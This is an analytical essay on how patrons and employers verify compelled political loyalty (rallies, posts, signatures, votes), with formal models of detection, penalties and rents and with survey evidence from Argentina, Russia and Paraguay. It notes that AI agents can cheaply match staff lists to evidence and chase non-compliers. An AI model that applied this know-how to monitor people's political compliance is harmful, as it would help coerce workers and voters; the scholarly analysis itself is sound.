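# How AI lowers the cost of verifying compelled displays of political loyalty

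## Patronage, coercion and the problem of checking who complied

A compelled display of political loyalty is a public act of support, such as attending a rally, voting, signing a petition or sharing a post, that people perform because someone with power over their job, income or housing requires it. Employers, parties and governments make such demands in democracies as well as dictatorships, and political scientists study them mostly as a form of clientelism, the trade of material benefits for political support. A demand has force only if somebody can find out who complied. *Russian officials entered public-sector employees’ data into an electronic database* (2026), a report by the independent Russian news site Meduza, describes one recent method. According to a teachers' union organiser, school employees in the city of Khabarovsk had to call a set number after voting in that September's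 parliamentary elections, and a database logged the call. Older methods relied mainly on the time of people who stood at the door with a list or went from flat to flat.

### Patrons, clients and brokers

A patron controls a job, benefit or favour that a client depends on, and asks for political support in return. In *Clientelism*, Trantidis (2025) imagines a small-town clerk (the client) who wants a transfer to a bigger city and asks the mayor (the patron), for whom the clerk voted, for help. The mayor promises to talk to the minister. Patrons usually have the upper hand, though Trantidis points out that a client who is wealthy or owns a large media company may have more bargaining power.

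Clientelism is the exchange of material benefits for political support, where the benefit depends on the support. In *Clientelism*, a review of the field, Hicken (2011) finds this dependence in every definition he surveys and illustrates it by contrasting Thailand with Singapore. In Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra's party promised poor rural voters cheap healthcare and a pause on farm debts. People in districts that had backed the opposition also received both, so this was ordinary targeted policy. In Singapore, the government began counting votes by ward, roughly an apartment block, in the 1980s. The ruling party practised clientelism by tying housing services to the result, and residents of a block that had voted for the opposition could expect to wait longest for improvements.

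Patronage is clientelism in which the benefit is a job, contract or other continuing position. Some scholars, including Trantidis, use the two words interchangeably, while others limit "patronage" to public-sector jobs. In Trantidis's imaginary country, a union of state employees tells its members to vote for the governing party, and the government reserves promotions for workers the union recommends. Such a position gives the patron a longer hold over the recipient than a bag of groceries does, because the patron can take the position back next year.

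Coercion means obtaining support by threatening to take away something the person already has or is entitled to. *On Domination and Inequality* (2017), a study of patronage politics in Argentina, reproduces a conversation in which people on a welfare plan worth 150 pesos a month say that the local go-betweens keep part of the money and cut off anyone who complains. They were entitled to the money, so the threat to stop it is coercion rather than the withdrawal of a favour.

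In practice, rewards and threats are hard to tell apart. A client who has had a council job for ten years will hear "we renew contracts for our supporters" as a threat, whatever the patron calls it. Hicken describes a long dispute over whether clients take part voluntarily. Scholars who treat clientelism as a bargain assume that either side can walk away. Others reply that a client acting alone can rarely punish a patron who breaks a promise, while the patron can punish the client in many ways. *Hitting Them With Carrots* (2018), which uses survey experiments and crowd-sourced reports of violations from Russia's 2011–12 elections, finds evidence that intimidation is more likely where votes are expensive to buy and where employers have more leverage over their staff. Pertsev (2026), in *The Kremlin Is Destroying Its Own System of Coerced Voting*, argues that late wages, pay cuts and layoffs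 have weakened that leverage, making Russian state employees harder to pressure into voting because their jobs are less worth protecting.

A broker is a go-between who delivers clients' support to the patron. Party workers are the classic brokers, but a head teacher who tells the staff to vote and then reports to the city's education department is also one. Before the 2026 parliamentary elections, Russia's presidential administration made mid-level managers answerable for turnout in state institutions and loyal companies, according to Meduza's *The Kremlin is sending ‘mobilizers’ to psychology classes to help boost turnout* (2026). Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi explain in *Political Machines at Work* that employers suit the role because they see their workers every day and expect to keep seeing them. Unlike a party volunteer handing out food, employers also control pay, promotion and dismissal.

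Politicians also need to check their brokers. In *Clientelism*, Graham, Larreguy and Querubín (2026) treat the relations between politician and broker and between broker and voter as agency problems, in which one side relies on another whose conduct it cannot fully see. A broker may keep the benefits, or claim credit for people who would have turned out anyway. This is one reason Argentine parties take attendance at rallies. In *Las señales del compromiso*, based on years of fieldwork at rallies, Szwarcberg (2016) notes that party leaders use the turnout to judge how many people each organiser can bring.

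### The commitment problem

Patrons and clients rarely exchange benefits and support at the same moment, so whoever delivers first risks getting nothing in return. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. They have worried most about clients failing to deliver, because the secret ballot lets a voter accept a gift from one party and vote for another. Schaffer and Schedler describe voters who take the money and vote as they had already planned as "earning unilateral gains" rather than selling their votes.

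Suppose a party gives groceries to fifty households with one voter each, then receives thirty votes. It does not know which of the fifty defected or how many of the thirty votes it bought, since some recipients would have supported it anyway and some votes may have come from households that received no groceries. Frye and colleagues explain that without names, the party cannot drop the defectors from its next distribution or single them out for punishment. A voter who understands this has little material reason to keep the bargain.

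Patrons have found several ways around this difficulty. One is to deal with the same people repeatedly. Hicken writes that over several elections a party can watch whether a client goes to rallies, turns out to vote or puts the right sticker in the window, and can then guess fairly well how the client votes. Another is to threaten a loss large enough that even a small chance of exposure frightens the client. Singapore's government used ward counts to reward voters by apartment block, so it did not need to know how any one resident had voted, although loyal residents of a disloyal block lost out because of their neighbours' choices.

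A patron can also ask for something easier to see than a vote. Turnout buying means rewarding or pressing people to vote at all, which a patron can check because observers can see who enters a polling station, even though the ballot is secret. It suits a patron who already expects most of them to vote the right way, and it can backfire with those who will not. Trantidis argues that patrons mainly want campaign workers, donors and public endorsements, which are easy to observe because their whole value lies in being public.

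Frye and colleagues measured how common such pressure was in Russian workplaces around the 2011 parliamentary elections. Of the employers they surveyed, 24 percent reported some political activity at work during the campaign, and 25 percent of employees said their employer had tried to influence whether they voted. Because people may be afraid to report threats, the researchers measured these with a list experiment. Respondents said how many statements on a list were true for them, but not which ones, and the researchers compared the counts from people whose list included the sensitive statement with the counts from people whose list omitted it. An estimated 15 percent believed that their job security, pay or benefits depended on turning out. If both figures are right, a good part of the pressure came without a penalty that workers took seriously.

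### The loyalty act and its four questions

A loyalty act is a visible act of political support that a patron requires a person to perform. Attending, posting, signing and voting are the common kinds. Verification means establishing that a named person did, or did not do, the required act, and it consists of answering four questions:

- Who acted?
- What did that person do?
- When and where?
- With what content?

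A hospital that orders its nurses to a Saturday rally has to check that each nurse came in person rather than sending someone else, that she attended rather than signing in at the gate and going home, and that the evidence comes from Saturday's rally rather than an earlier one. If she held a placard, the hospital also has to check what was written on it. Each kind of evidence leaves some of these questions open. A headcount gives the size of the crowd but no names. A selfie shows a face in front of a stage but may be a year old. An attendance sheet has a name and a date, but anyone could have written them.

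Patrons do not always need all four answers. A mayor who wants a full square for the cameras may need only a headcount. The mayor needs names to reward or punish individuals.

### Voluntary support and the search for dissent

Two neighbouring phenomena can look much like compelled loyalty from outside.

People also willingly support politicians, including those who have done them favours. The American Prospect reports from Argentina that brokers seldom need to force anyone to a rally, and that many shantytown residents go out of genuine gratitude. Szwarcberg cites two residents of one such neighbourhood who held opposite views of the same party boss, Matilde. One said Matilde used idle men to paint slogans and beat drums, then paid them with food or a piece of meat. The other said Matilde had helped her mother when the family had nothing, so of course her mother went to the rallies. The men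 and the mother may have stood in the same crowd. Some gifts also come without a demand. Szwarcberg elsewhere quotes a party operative who hands out bags of food, tells people to take them because they need them, and leaves. Attending a rally is a loyalty act only if the person would have faced consequences for staying away, and a photograph of the crowd doesn't show who would have.

Surveillance of dissent is the other related practice. A security service that hunts for critics is looking for a forbidden act, such as a leaflet, a joke or a meeting. It can start from a tip-off and needs no file on people who never come to its notice. Verifying a required act starts from a complete list of the people who must perform it. The checker crosses off everyone recorded as having complied and suspects whoever remains. Losing the record of a required visit therefore gets an innocent person into trouble,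 whereas losing the evidence of a forbidden leaflet lets a guilty person escape.

Soviet elections show how officials used lists to check who had voted, and how much labour this took. TIME's *Soviet Union*, a report on an election in the 1980s with only approved candidates, describes about a million volunteer agitators who called on every household in the country during the sixty days before the vote. That is roughly one agitator for every 175 people who voted in 1979, when official turnout was 99.99 percent. People who didn't vote were no longer openly punished, as they had been under Stalin, but officials might make a note in their police files. *Memories of elections during the Soviet occupation* (Leivat, 2015) includes the recollection of an Estonian who turned 18 on election day, spent most of it at the beach and reached the polling station at six in the evening. The officials were furious,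 because everyone else on the list had voted and they could have closed at noon if this one voter had come earlier.

Not every dictatorship wants such displays. Linz and Stepan, in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, distinguish types of regime partly by mobilization. In their account, totalitarian governments enrol people in compulsory organisations and try to work up enthusiasm, whereas authoritarian ones mostly do without mass mobilization and are content with a passive public. Russia's recent practice falls between the two. By Pertsev's account, the authorities stopped trying to cultivate real support and concentrated on turnout, and they did not care whether people voted willingly. They demanded a single act, voting at election time, and to get it they kept databases of everyone who depended on the state.

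### Hard cases

The definition requires that the act be visible, that it express political support, and that people who refuse lose something the patron controls. In ordinary working life, it is sometimes unclear whether one of these conditions is met.

In 2019 President Trump spoke at a petrochemical plant that Shell was building in Pennsylvania. According to TIME, a contractor told union leaders in a memo that attendance was "not mandatory" and added "NO SCAN, NO PAY". Workers who stayed away also risked losing overtime pay later in the week. A union leader said a missed day could cost a worker up to $700. According to WHYY's *Pa. workers forced to choose between watching Trump, no pay*, Shell said it treated the day as paid training with a guest speaker, and anyone who preferred not to attend could take paid leave. The visit was an official White House event rather than a campaign rally,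 and the steamfitters' business manager welcomed it because the plant meant jobs.

Attendance was clearly checked, since each worker had to scan an identity card. There was also a clear penalty for staying away, though the offer of paid leave reduced it to the loss of a day's holiday. It is less clear whether attending counted as a show of political support. The event's official status suggests that it did not, but the president attacked Democratic candidates and urged the workers to vote out any union leader who failed to back him, and the memo forbade anything that could look like resistance. Calling attendance "not mandatory" does not settle whether it was a loyalty act. Standing silently in that crowd was a mild one for a worker who would rather have stayed away, while a colleague who was glad to go had a day out on full pay.

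An oath of office easily meets most of the definition, because a new judge or minister must swear it to take the post, and a ceremony with witnesses and a fixed text settles all four questions. An oath to a constitution or to the duties of the job still falls outside the definition, because a supporter of any party can say the words, but an oath of personal loyalty to a president or a ruling party meets it in full. This distinction is of little use where the constitution itself gives one party the right to rule.

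The third case is a message in the staff chat asking everybody to share the company's latest post. If the post advertises a sale, the message is not political. If it praises a candidate, whether the message is coercive depends on what happens to those who ignore it. It is a request if the manager never checks who shared the post, but it becomes an order once someone in the personnel office compares the shares with the staff list and the list influences bonuses. The wording is a poor guide because officials can disguise their orders. Those in Khabarovsk gave instructions orally so that they could later call them "recommendations". Frye and colleagues add that managers have so much power over workers that even an innocent-looking appeal to vote carries a hint of threat. That warning is reasonable, but taken strictly it would make every political remark by a boss coercive. The existence of a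 list is a more useful sign, although a boss with five employees can keep track without one.

### Four kinds of act compared

Attendance, online expression, signatures and votes differ in which of the four questions they leave unanswered. The table assumes that the patron has no special technology and that people vote by ordinary secret paper ballot.

| Act | Who acted? | What was done? | When and where? | With what content? |
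|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending a rally | Needs a roll call, a badge or someone who knows the faces | Arrival is easy to see; staying to the end is harder | The event fixes both | Presence alone says little; slogans and conduct need watching |
| Posting or sharing online | Easy with a known account, hard with an anonymous or second one | The post is its own record until its owner deletes or hides it | The platform shows the time; the place seldom matters | Open to anyone who reads it |
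| Signing a petition | The name is there, but another hand may have written it | The signature is the act | Depends on the honesty of the signer or collector | The petition fixes the text for everyone |
| Voting | Officials check each voter against the roll | Turnout is on record, if the patron can get at it | The polling station fixes both | Hidden by design |

Voting differs from other compelled displays of loyalty because the state already keeps a full list of voters and identifies each person who comes. But it conceals how each person voted, which is what the patron most wants to know. A photograph of the marked ballot can reveal this, and so can a change in the voting system. Pertsev writes that remote electronic voting in Russia promised to let the authorities verify whether people had voted and how they had probably voted.

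Attending a rally does not prove how someone will vote, yet parties go to great trouble to fill rallies. Szwarcberg argues that rallies partly replace checking the ballot. Once the neighbourhood has seen a woman at one candidate's event, rival candidates will not spend benefits on her. Her access to help now depends on that candidate winning, so she has a reason to vote for him even in secret. The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Public attendance plausibly closes off other patrons, which leaves her less to gain by defecting. But a single ballot hardly ever decides an election, so a voter who dislikes the candidate could still vote against him at almost no risk.

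Online posts and signatures leave a lasting record, and the patron's difficulty is reading it. Someone has to open hundreds of profiles, decipher handwriting, match nicknames to a staff list and notice when a shared post carries a sarcastic caption. Until recently only people could do most of this. Current AI models can read text, handwriting and photographs, transcribe speech and work across languages. Meduza used one to translate its Khabarovsk report from Russian, with an editor reviewing the draft. Models working as agents can also act on what they read. Given a staff list and a folder of screenshots, a model can match the two, list the missing names, send each person a reminder, judge any excuses and write the summary for the manager.

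## How the chance of being caught sets the price of obedience

Software that matches a staff list to a folder of screenshots lowers the monitoring cost, c, the amount the patron spends to verify one act by one person. The patron can then check more people for the same money, which raises the detection probability, p, the chance that a person who does not comply is caught. Economists and political scientists have worked out the effect of a higher p for a party that hands out gifts at elections, an authority that threatens a penalty, and an employer whose jobs are worth keeping. In each case obedience gets cheaper as p rises, and most of the saving usually comes while p is still low.

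### Gifts that continue from election to election

Stokes (2005), in *Perverse Accountability*, tries to explain how vote buying survives the secret ballot. The title refers to parties judging voters, when in a democracy voters are supposed to judge parties. The commitment problem would defeat any deal between a party and a voter who met only once, so Stokes assumes that they meet at every election, indefinitely. In Lima she had seen what happens without this repeated contact. Shortly before the 1985 elections, a party with no roots in a working-class neighbourhood opened a soup kitchen there. Residents correctly predicted that it would disappear after election day, and they were unmoved by the party's appeal.

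The model places two parties on a line of political opinion. The machine, as political scientists call a party that runs on such exchanges, stands at x₁ and its rival at x₂, with x\* halfway between them. A voter at position xᵢ dislikes voting for a party by half the square of the distance to it. Subtracting one party's figure from the other's gives the cost to this voter of choosing the machine over the rival. Call it k:

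k = (x₂ − x₁)(xᵢ − x\*)

Voters near the midpoint between the two parties lose little by voting for the one they like less, and all voters lose little when the parties' positions are close. The party machine offers a gift worth b to the voter to offset this loss.

A loyal voter, on the machine's side of the midpoint, has a negative k and votes for the machine without a gift. If she wanted one, she would have to threaten to vote at every later election for a party she likes less, and the machine has no reason to believe her. An opposition voter has a k larger than b, so the gift is too small to change her vote. Weakly opposed voters have a k between zero and b. They prefer the rival but would switch for the gift, and Stokes concludes that the machine should spend its money on them.

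The machine and a weakly opposed voter are in a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which both sides gain from cooperating but each gains more by cheating a cooperative partner. In Stokes's example, each side gets 3 if the machine gives and the voter delivers, and 2 if neither does. If only one side cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Cooperation can last if each side responds to a single betrayal by refusing all later exchanges, and Argentine party workers described doing roughly that. One Peronist organiser said "He's dead. He died, forever" when asked how she treated a person who had accepted favours and then seemed to have voted for another party.

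To work out the voter's decision, let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the voter gives to the next election relative to this one.

1. A voter who takes the gift and votes for the rival saves k now.
2. With probability p the machine finds out and stops the gifts. From the next election on, the voter goes without b but no longer has to bear k, so each election brings a loss of b − k.
3. Over all later elections, each one weighted by a further β, that loss adds up to β/(1 − β) × (b − k).
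4. The voter therefore keeps the bargain if k ≤ p × β/(1 − β) × (b − k).
5. Collecting the terms in k gives k ≤ λb, where λ = pβ/(1 − β + pβ).

The result, λ, is the share of the weakly opposed range that the machine can buy. If λ is 0.5, the machine can buy any voter whose k is at most half the value of the gift. (Stokes in one sentence describes p as the chance of escaping detection, but her formula works only if p is the chance of detection.) The formula also implies that a voter with a given k costs at least k/λ. The table assumes that β is 0.9 and that the voter has $12 worth of reluctance to overcome.

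| Chance of detection, p | Share of the range for sale, λ | Smallest gift that buys this voter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | $145 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | $25 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | $15 |
| 1 | 0.90 | $13 |

Raising the chance of catching this voter from 1% to 10% saves the party $120, while raising it from 50% to 100% saves little more than a dollar. Even with certain detection, λ rises only to 0.9, because the voter can still cheat once before the gifts end.

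A little monitoring achieves most of the possible reduction in the gift only if voters are patient. With β at 0.5, raising p from 0.1 to 1 lifts λ from 0.09 to 0.50 and cuts the necessary gift from $132 to $24, so a party that already catches one defector in ten would still gain a good deal from better checks. Elections are years apart, and someone who is short of food this week may not care much about a bag of groceries at the next one. Stokes also predicts that machines will buy poor voters because a small gift means more to them, but the same poverty could make a distant reward a weak form of discipline. A patron who can give or withhold something every month is better able to enforce loyalty.

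### What the Argentine surveys found

Stokes tested the model in Argentina, where each party had its own ballot slip listing its candidates. Voters put one slip in an envelope, and could pick it up in the voting booth or accept it from a party worker beforehand. A Peronist organiser explained that party workers handed people the slip in a taxi hired by the party and then put them straight into the queue, so that only someone "really sneaky" could swap it in the booth. Nineteenth-century American parties had printed their ballots on paper of a distinctive weight or colour for similar reasons. Party officials standing near New Jersey's first voting machines could work out a voter's choice from the clicks the machines made.

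Her main survey, in December 2001 and January 2002, covered 1,920 voters in three provinces. Twelve percent of low-income respondents (89 of 734) said that a party had given them goods during the campaign two months before. Most had received food, and others mentioned mattresses, clothing or building materials. About one in five low-income voters said the goods had influenced their vote. Stokes suspects that people under-reported, because only 7 percent of the whole sample reported receiving anything, while 44 percent said that parties had handed out goods in their neighbourhood.

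Stokes used the party slips to compare voters whom a party could watch more and less closely. About 15 percent of the sample had voted with a slip from a party worker. They were more likely than others to have received goods and to say that the goods had swayed them. For a voter with the lowest income, education and housing quality, she estimates a 13 percent chance of receiving a reward and being influenced by it if a party worker supplied the slip, against 7 percent if the voter found it in the booth. The chance for a voter at the top of all three scales was 0.2 percent. People in smaller towns, where neighbours know more about each other, also received more and responded more. The effect is in the direction the model predicts, but its size is much less certain, since the margins of error run from 7 to 22 percent for the 13 percent estimate and from 4 to 12 percent for the 7 percent estimate.

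The comparison could also mean that the party delivered slips to its faithful supporters as a service, in which case loyalty would explain both the slip and the vote. Stokes answers that party workers said they concentrated on waverers, who might change the slip in the booth. Voters' opinions support her only in part. Among people who had received rewards, 10 percent rated the Peronists "very good", compared with 31 percent of people who had not, so the party seemed to pass over its most devoted followers. But nearly 60 percent of recipients rated it "good", and Peronist sympathisers were more likely than others to receive something. If the party was targeting waverers, weakly opposed voters should have come first. Stokes suggests that some of the people who answered "good" were close to indifferent, or had warmed to the party because of the gift.

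Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter (2014) report in *Varieties of Clientelism* that the survey fits turnout buying better than vote buying, a simpler explanation that Nichter had put forward earlier. A party that gives food to lukewarm supporters to get them to vote would produce this pattern.

Stokes's model excludes that strategy because everyone in it votes. Gans-Morse and colleagues add the burden of getting to the polls, so a party can also pay its own supporters to turn out or pay opponents to stay at home. Persuading an opponent to switch is worth twice as much as either, since the party gains a vote and its rival loses one. But when votes become harder to monitor, the party in their model spends less on changing votes and more on changing who turns up, which it can check by watching the polling place. They quote a Democratic state chairman in New York who reasoned the same way after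 the secret ballot was introduced there. He said that nobody could tell how a man voted in the booth, but a man who stayed at home had plainly earned his money. When one kind of act becomes easier to check, demands should likewise shift towards it, while demands for other acts could rise or fall.

A second survey, in July and August 2003, asked 2,000 people in four Argentine provinces whether party workers could find out how a person in their neighbourhood had voted, even though the vote was secret. Thirty-seven percent said yes, 51 percent said no and the rest did not know. A woman in a small town told Stokes's team she had learned from people at the local Peronist office that her cousin had voted for a rival candidate, and the cousin confirmed it. Political scientists dispute how often parties monitor individual votes, but the voter in the model acts on his or her own estimate of p. If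 37 percent of people think a party can see their vote, the party may get much of the benefit of monitoring without doing any.

Stokes assumes that only one machine courts a given voter, as do Gans-Morse and colleagues, so neither works out what happens when two parties bid against each other. Stokes also takes p as given. She describes the neighbours, taxis and party offices that produce it, but her equations leave out what they cost.

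### Penalties and spot checks

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, did put a price on detection. He treats offenders as people who compare what they gain from an offence with the punishment and the chance of receiving it. In the case of a compelled display of loyalty, the offence is failing to perform the act. Let e stand for the burden of the act, meaning what complying costs the person in time, money, risk or conscience, and let F stand for the penalty, meaning what a person loses if judged not to have complied. Someone who skips the rally saves e and loses F with probability p. Complying is therefore the better choice if

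pF ≥ e

Suppose giving up a Saturday for a rally costs a nurse the equivalent of $20. A $500 penalty will bring her there if her chance of being caught is at least 4 percent, because 4 percent of $500 is $20. With a $40 penalty, the chance must be at least 50 percent. If a check always exposes an absentee, the hospital has to check those same shares of its staff. Now suppose each check costs $5 in a clerk's time, and software later cuts that to one cent. Both prices are invented.

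| Penalty, F | Share of staff to check | Cost per employee at $5 a check | Cost per employee at 1 cent a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 4% | $0.20 | $0.0004 |
| $40 | 50% | $2.50 | $0.005 |
| $20 | 100% | $5.00 | $0.01 |

In a hospital network with 10,000 employees, the clerk's checks would cost $2,000 per rally with the harsh penalty and $25,000 with the $40 penalty. At one cent per check, the totals would be $4 and $50, a difference too small to matter.

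Becker saw that expensive checks strongly favour harsh punishment. If people respond only to the product pF, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and severely punish those who are caught. He suggests this is why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined rather severe punishments with a low chance of capture. A higher chance of conviction would have required more policemen, judges and juries, while a harsher sentence seemed to cost nothing extra. Wages and salaries still made up 85 to 90 percent of police costs in the American figures he cites. He also notes that better technology, including fingerprinting, wiretapping and computers, makes a given level of enforcement cheaper.

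An employer can go only so far in using harsher penalties to make up for fewer checks. It can't take more from a nurse than the job is worth to her, and if it dismisses her, the hospital loses a nurse. Docking her bonus saves it money. Becker similarly distinguishes prison, which burdens other people as well as the prisoner, from fines, which mostly transfer money. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 employees will stay away whatever the threat. If the network checked 4 percent of the staff and dismissed those it caught, it would have to dismiss about eight people after each rally and explain why. If it checked half the staff and deducted $40 from each absentee it caught, it would collect about $4,000 from about a hundred people and keep everybody at work. Cheap checks make such mild penalties workable, and a patron can impose a mild penalty much more often than a harsh one.

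*Deterrence*, Nagin's review of research on crime, gives a further reason to expect certainty to work. It concludes, partly from natural experiments, that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Young people in Florida did not measurably reduce their offending when they turned 18, although they then faced adult courts and harsher sentences. In California, a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. People there with two serious convictions had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than a similar group who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one, a modest effect for so large a threat.

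The closest parallel to compelled loyalty in Nagin's review is a randomised trial of ways to make people pay court-ordered fines. Paying a fine is also a required act, and the court starts with a list of everyone who owes one. The imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin stresses that the consequence must still be unpleasant, so certainty alone would not have been enough.

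These findings mean that p and F are not interchangeable in the way the simple product implies. Becker's explanation is that offenders who respond more to p than to F must like risk. Nagin instead attributes the difference to the social consequences of arrest, which brings disapproval from friends and family and damages a person's standing however light the sentence. His explanation may not apply to politics, where a teacher's friends may think more of her for skipping the governor's rally. The advantage of certainty over severity could therefore be smaller for loyalty acts than for crimes, and perhaps absent where the demand is unpopular.

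*Hitting Them With Carrots*, a study of Russian workplaces by Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi, concludes that employers with a strong hold over their staff can sometimes intimidate them without actively monitoring them, while employers with a weaker hold use monitoring to supplement intimidation. The condition pF ≥ e predicts this. A worker in a town with one big factory stands to lose so much that even a remote chance of exposure is enough to secure obedience. The condition also applies to the Russian state employees whose jobs, by Pertsev's account, have become less worth protecting. If F halves, the authorities must double p to get the same obedience.

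The condition is a simplification. It assigns everyone the same e, although some of the staff would go to the rally gladly and others would refuse whatever the penalty. It assumes that nobody who complied gets punished by mistake. It also treats each person's decision as separate from everyone else's. A hospital can discipline one absent nurse, but if half the nurses stay away it can hardly discipline them all and keep its wards open, so the F each nurse faces depends on what she expects her colleagues to do.

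### Jobs worth keeping

A penalty of dismissal frightens only those whose jobs are better than what they could get elsewhere, and somebody has to pay for the difference. Let R be the amount by which the patron's job beats the client's next best option each month, after subtracting the burden of the political duties. Let T be the number of months for which a dismissed client would go without it. Dismissal then costs the client R × T. Putting that in place of F gives pRT ≥ e, or

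R ≥ e/(pT)

Economists call R a rent, meaning pay above the minimum needed to get someone to take the job. A patron who detects disobedience twice as often needs to pay only half the rent.

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, derived the same relation for ordinary effort at work. Their employers cannot watch everyone all the time. If a worker who got the sack for shirking could walk into an equally good job the next morning, the sack would be no threat and everybody would shirk. So each firm tries to pay more than the going wage. As all firms do this, labour becomes more expensive, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal painful. In their "no-shirking condition", workers make the effort only if the wage w satisfies

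w ≥ w̄ + e + e(a + s + r)/q

Here w̄ is the unemployment benefit, e is the burden of the effort and q is the rate at which the firm detects shirking. The rate at which unemployed people find jobs is a, the rate at which workers leave for other reasons is s, and the interest rate is r. Acemoglu (2024) shows in *Efficiency Wages*, a set of lecture slides on the model, that having the job is worth the monthly surplus divided by a + s + r. If T is 1/(a + s + r), this equals the surplus multiplied by T, so the last term of the condition is e/(qT), which is the rent e/(pT) with q in place of p.

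Suppose a clerk who was dismissed would have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a comparable job. Adding a 2 percent monthly chance of leaving anyway and monthly interest of half a percent gives a T of 8 months. If the clerk would give up $20 a month to avoid the political duties, the patron must pay a rent of $25 a month when p is 0.1, $5 when it is 0.5 and $2.50 when detection is certain. In a town where the monthly chance of finding a comparable job is only 2 percent, T rises to about 22 months and the rent at p = 0.1 falls to $9. A depressed local economy therefore lowers the rent the patron must pay, as better monitoring does.

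The patron pays the rent on top of compensation for the duties themselves. A client who got less than $20 a month extra for $20 worth of trouble would do better to quit, however closely the patron watched. The clerk's political work therefore costs the patron $45 a month when p is 0.1 and $22.50 when detection is certain. Certain detection halves the price of the clerk's obedience, but better checking cannot bring it below $20.

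The patron also pays for checks, which cost cp per client each month if each check costs c and the patron checks each client with probability p. The rent costs e/(pT), so more checking saves on rent up to a point. The sum is lowest when p equals the square root of e/(cT). At $5 a check, the patron in the clerk's town does best by checking about 71 percent of clients each month, spending $3.54 per client on checks and the same on rents. At one cent a check, the patron does best by checking everyone, and the two costs together fall from $7.07 to $2.51. Including the $20 for the duties, the total drops from about $27 to $22.50, so making checks five hundred times cheaper reduces the price of a client by one sixth. The saving would be larger for a patron who had been checking hardly anyone, whether for lack of staff or because clerks covered for each other.

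These limits apply to patronage, in which the patron has to supply the benefit, but not to coercion. The go-betweens who controlled the 150-peso welfare plan in Argentina did not have to fund it, and a recipient who gave up the money to escape their demands would be worse off than before. For a patron in that position, the price of obedience is little more than the cost of checking and occasionally carrying out a threat.

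Robinson and Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of Clientelism*, ask why politicians so often pay supporters with jobs, which can be a wasteful way to transfer money. They argue that jobs help because neither side can be sure the other will keep its promise. A politician can give a job to one person and later withdraw it, whereas a new road benefits supporters and opponents alike and cannot be taken back from a voter who defects. A job also ties the holder's future income to the politician staying in office, because a successor may give the post to somebody else. The holder therefore has a reason to want the politician to win, and the politician has a reason to keep employing a supporter.

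In a large city, wanting the patron to win gives a jobholder little reason to vote for the patron because, as with Szwarcberg's rally-goers, one ballot hardly ever decides the result. The patron therefore still needs some way to see what the jobholder does. In a village where forty votes decide the mayor, one ballot is more likely to matter, so the jobholder may vote for the patron with almost no monitoring.

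Robinson and Verdier also show that making such job offers worth honouring leads politicians to supply public goods inefficiently. Rewarding supporters with jobs becomes relatively attractive where inequality is high and productivity is low. The rent formula offers one possible explanation for the inefficiency. A road or school that brings better private jobs to the district raises w̄ and shortens T, which increases what a patron must pay each client on the payroll. A patron who depends on those clients therefore has a reason not to build it.

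Neither model of employment includes a political reputation that follows the worker. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that dismissal carries no stigma, so a sacked worker has the same prospects as any other job seeker. If other employers learn that a clerk lost her post for disloyalty and refuse to hire her, her T grows from months to years, and every patron in the district can pay less for the same obedience.

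## Does checking limit patronage? Evidence on voters and brokers

A voter in Stokes's model keeps the bargain because the party may find out if she breaks it. In 2020 the political scientists Allen Hicken and Noah Nathan argued that few real bargains between parties and voters work this way. In the recent fieldwork they reviewed, they found very little sign of parties checking on individual voters or punishing those who defected, and many politicians who handed out gifts knowing they could not enforce the deal. They concluded that the commitment problem is a red herring and that clientelism does not need monitoring. If they are right, easier checks would change little, because the difficulty of checking was never what held patrons back.

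The dispute is partly about definitions. A gift that nobody follows up on does not depend on the recipient's support, so it is not clientelism by the definitions in Hicken's earlier review. *The third wave of studies on clientelism in Latin America*, a critical review, cites Hicken and Nathan for the point that scholars often describe practices that do not fit their own definitions. For instance, candidates without a strong party sometimes pay well-connected brokers, who then make small payments to people they already count as their voters. Hardly anyone checks what the brokers or voters do in return.

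A party can have good reasons to give without checking. The gift may bring out supporters who would otherwise stay home. It may also show that the candidate has a real chance of winning, an explanation that Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, attribute to earlier research. Or recipients may feel they owe something in return.

### Voters who return favours

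In *Vote-Buying and Reciprocity*, Finan and Schechter (2011) tested whether parties look for people with a strong sense of obligation. They worked in rural Paraguay, where candidates rely on local middlemen to deal with voters. In 2002, villagers had played a game in which one player received 8,000 guaraníes (about $1.60) and could send some of it to an anonymous second player. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the second player decided how much to give back. Finan and Schechter took the share a person returned after a generous transfer (half the money or more) and subtracted the share the same person returned after a stingy one (a quarter). Someone who is simply generous returns a lot in both cases, so the difference isolates the habit of treating people as they have treated you.

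In a survey after the 2006 municipal elections, 26 percent of villagers said that a party had offered them something, such as money, food or medicine. The average offer was worth $48, about two weeks' pay for farm labour. Finan and Schechter had both game and survey results for 140 people. Among them, those whose reciprocity score was one standard deviation higher were 44 percent more likely to have received an offer. Because the players were anonymous and met only once, the score reflects a general tendency to reciprocate rather than friendship with a particular middleman.

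The middlemen apparently knew whom to approach. Finan and Schechter interviewed 38 of them in 2010 and found that they knew 87 percent of the villagers on the researchers' list. The middlemen's answers about each villager's land and schooling correlated with the villager's own answers, and their guesses about how generously each villager would behave in a game correlated with how the villager did behave.

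The middlemen were less well informed about voting. They believed that 89 percent of the villagers they knew had voted, while only 70 percent of villagers said they had. The two figures cover somewhat different people, and four years had passed since the election, but the gap does not suggest that anyone had kept careful records of turnout. The two surveys also agreed poorly about who had received offers. Middlemen were only about five percentage points more likely to say a villager had received an offer if the villager reported one. With reports this noisy and a sample of 140, the 44 percent is a rough estimate.

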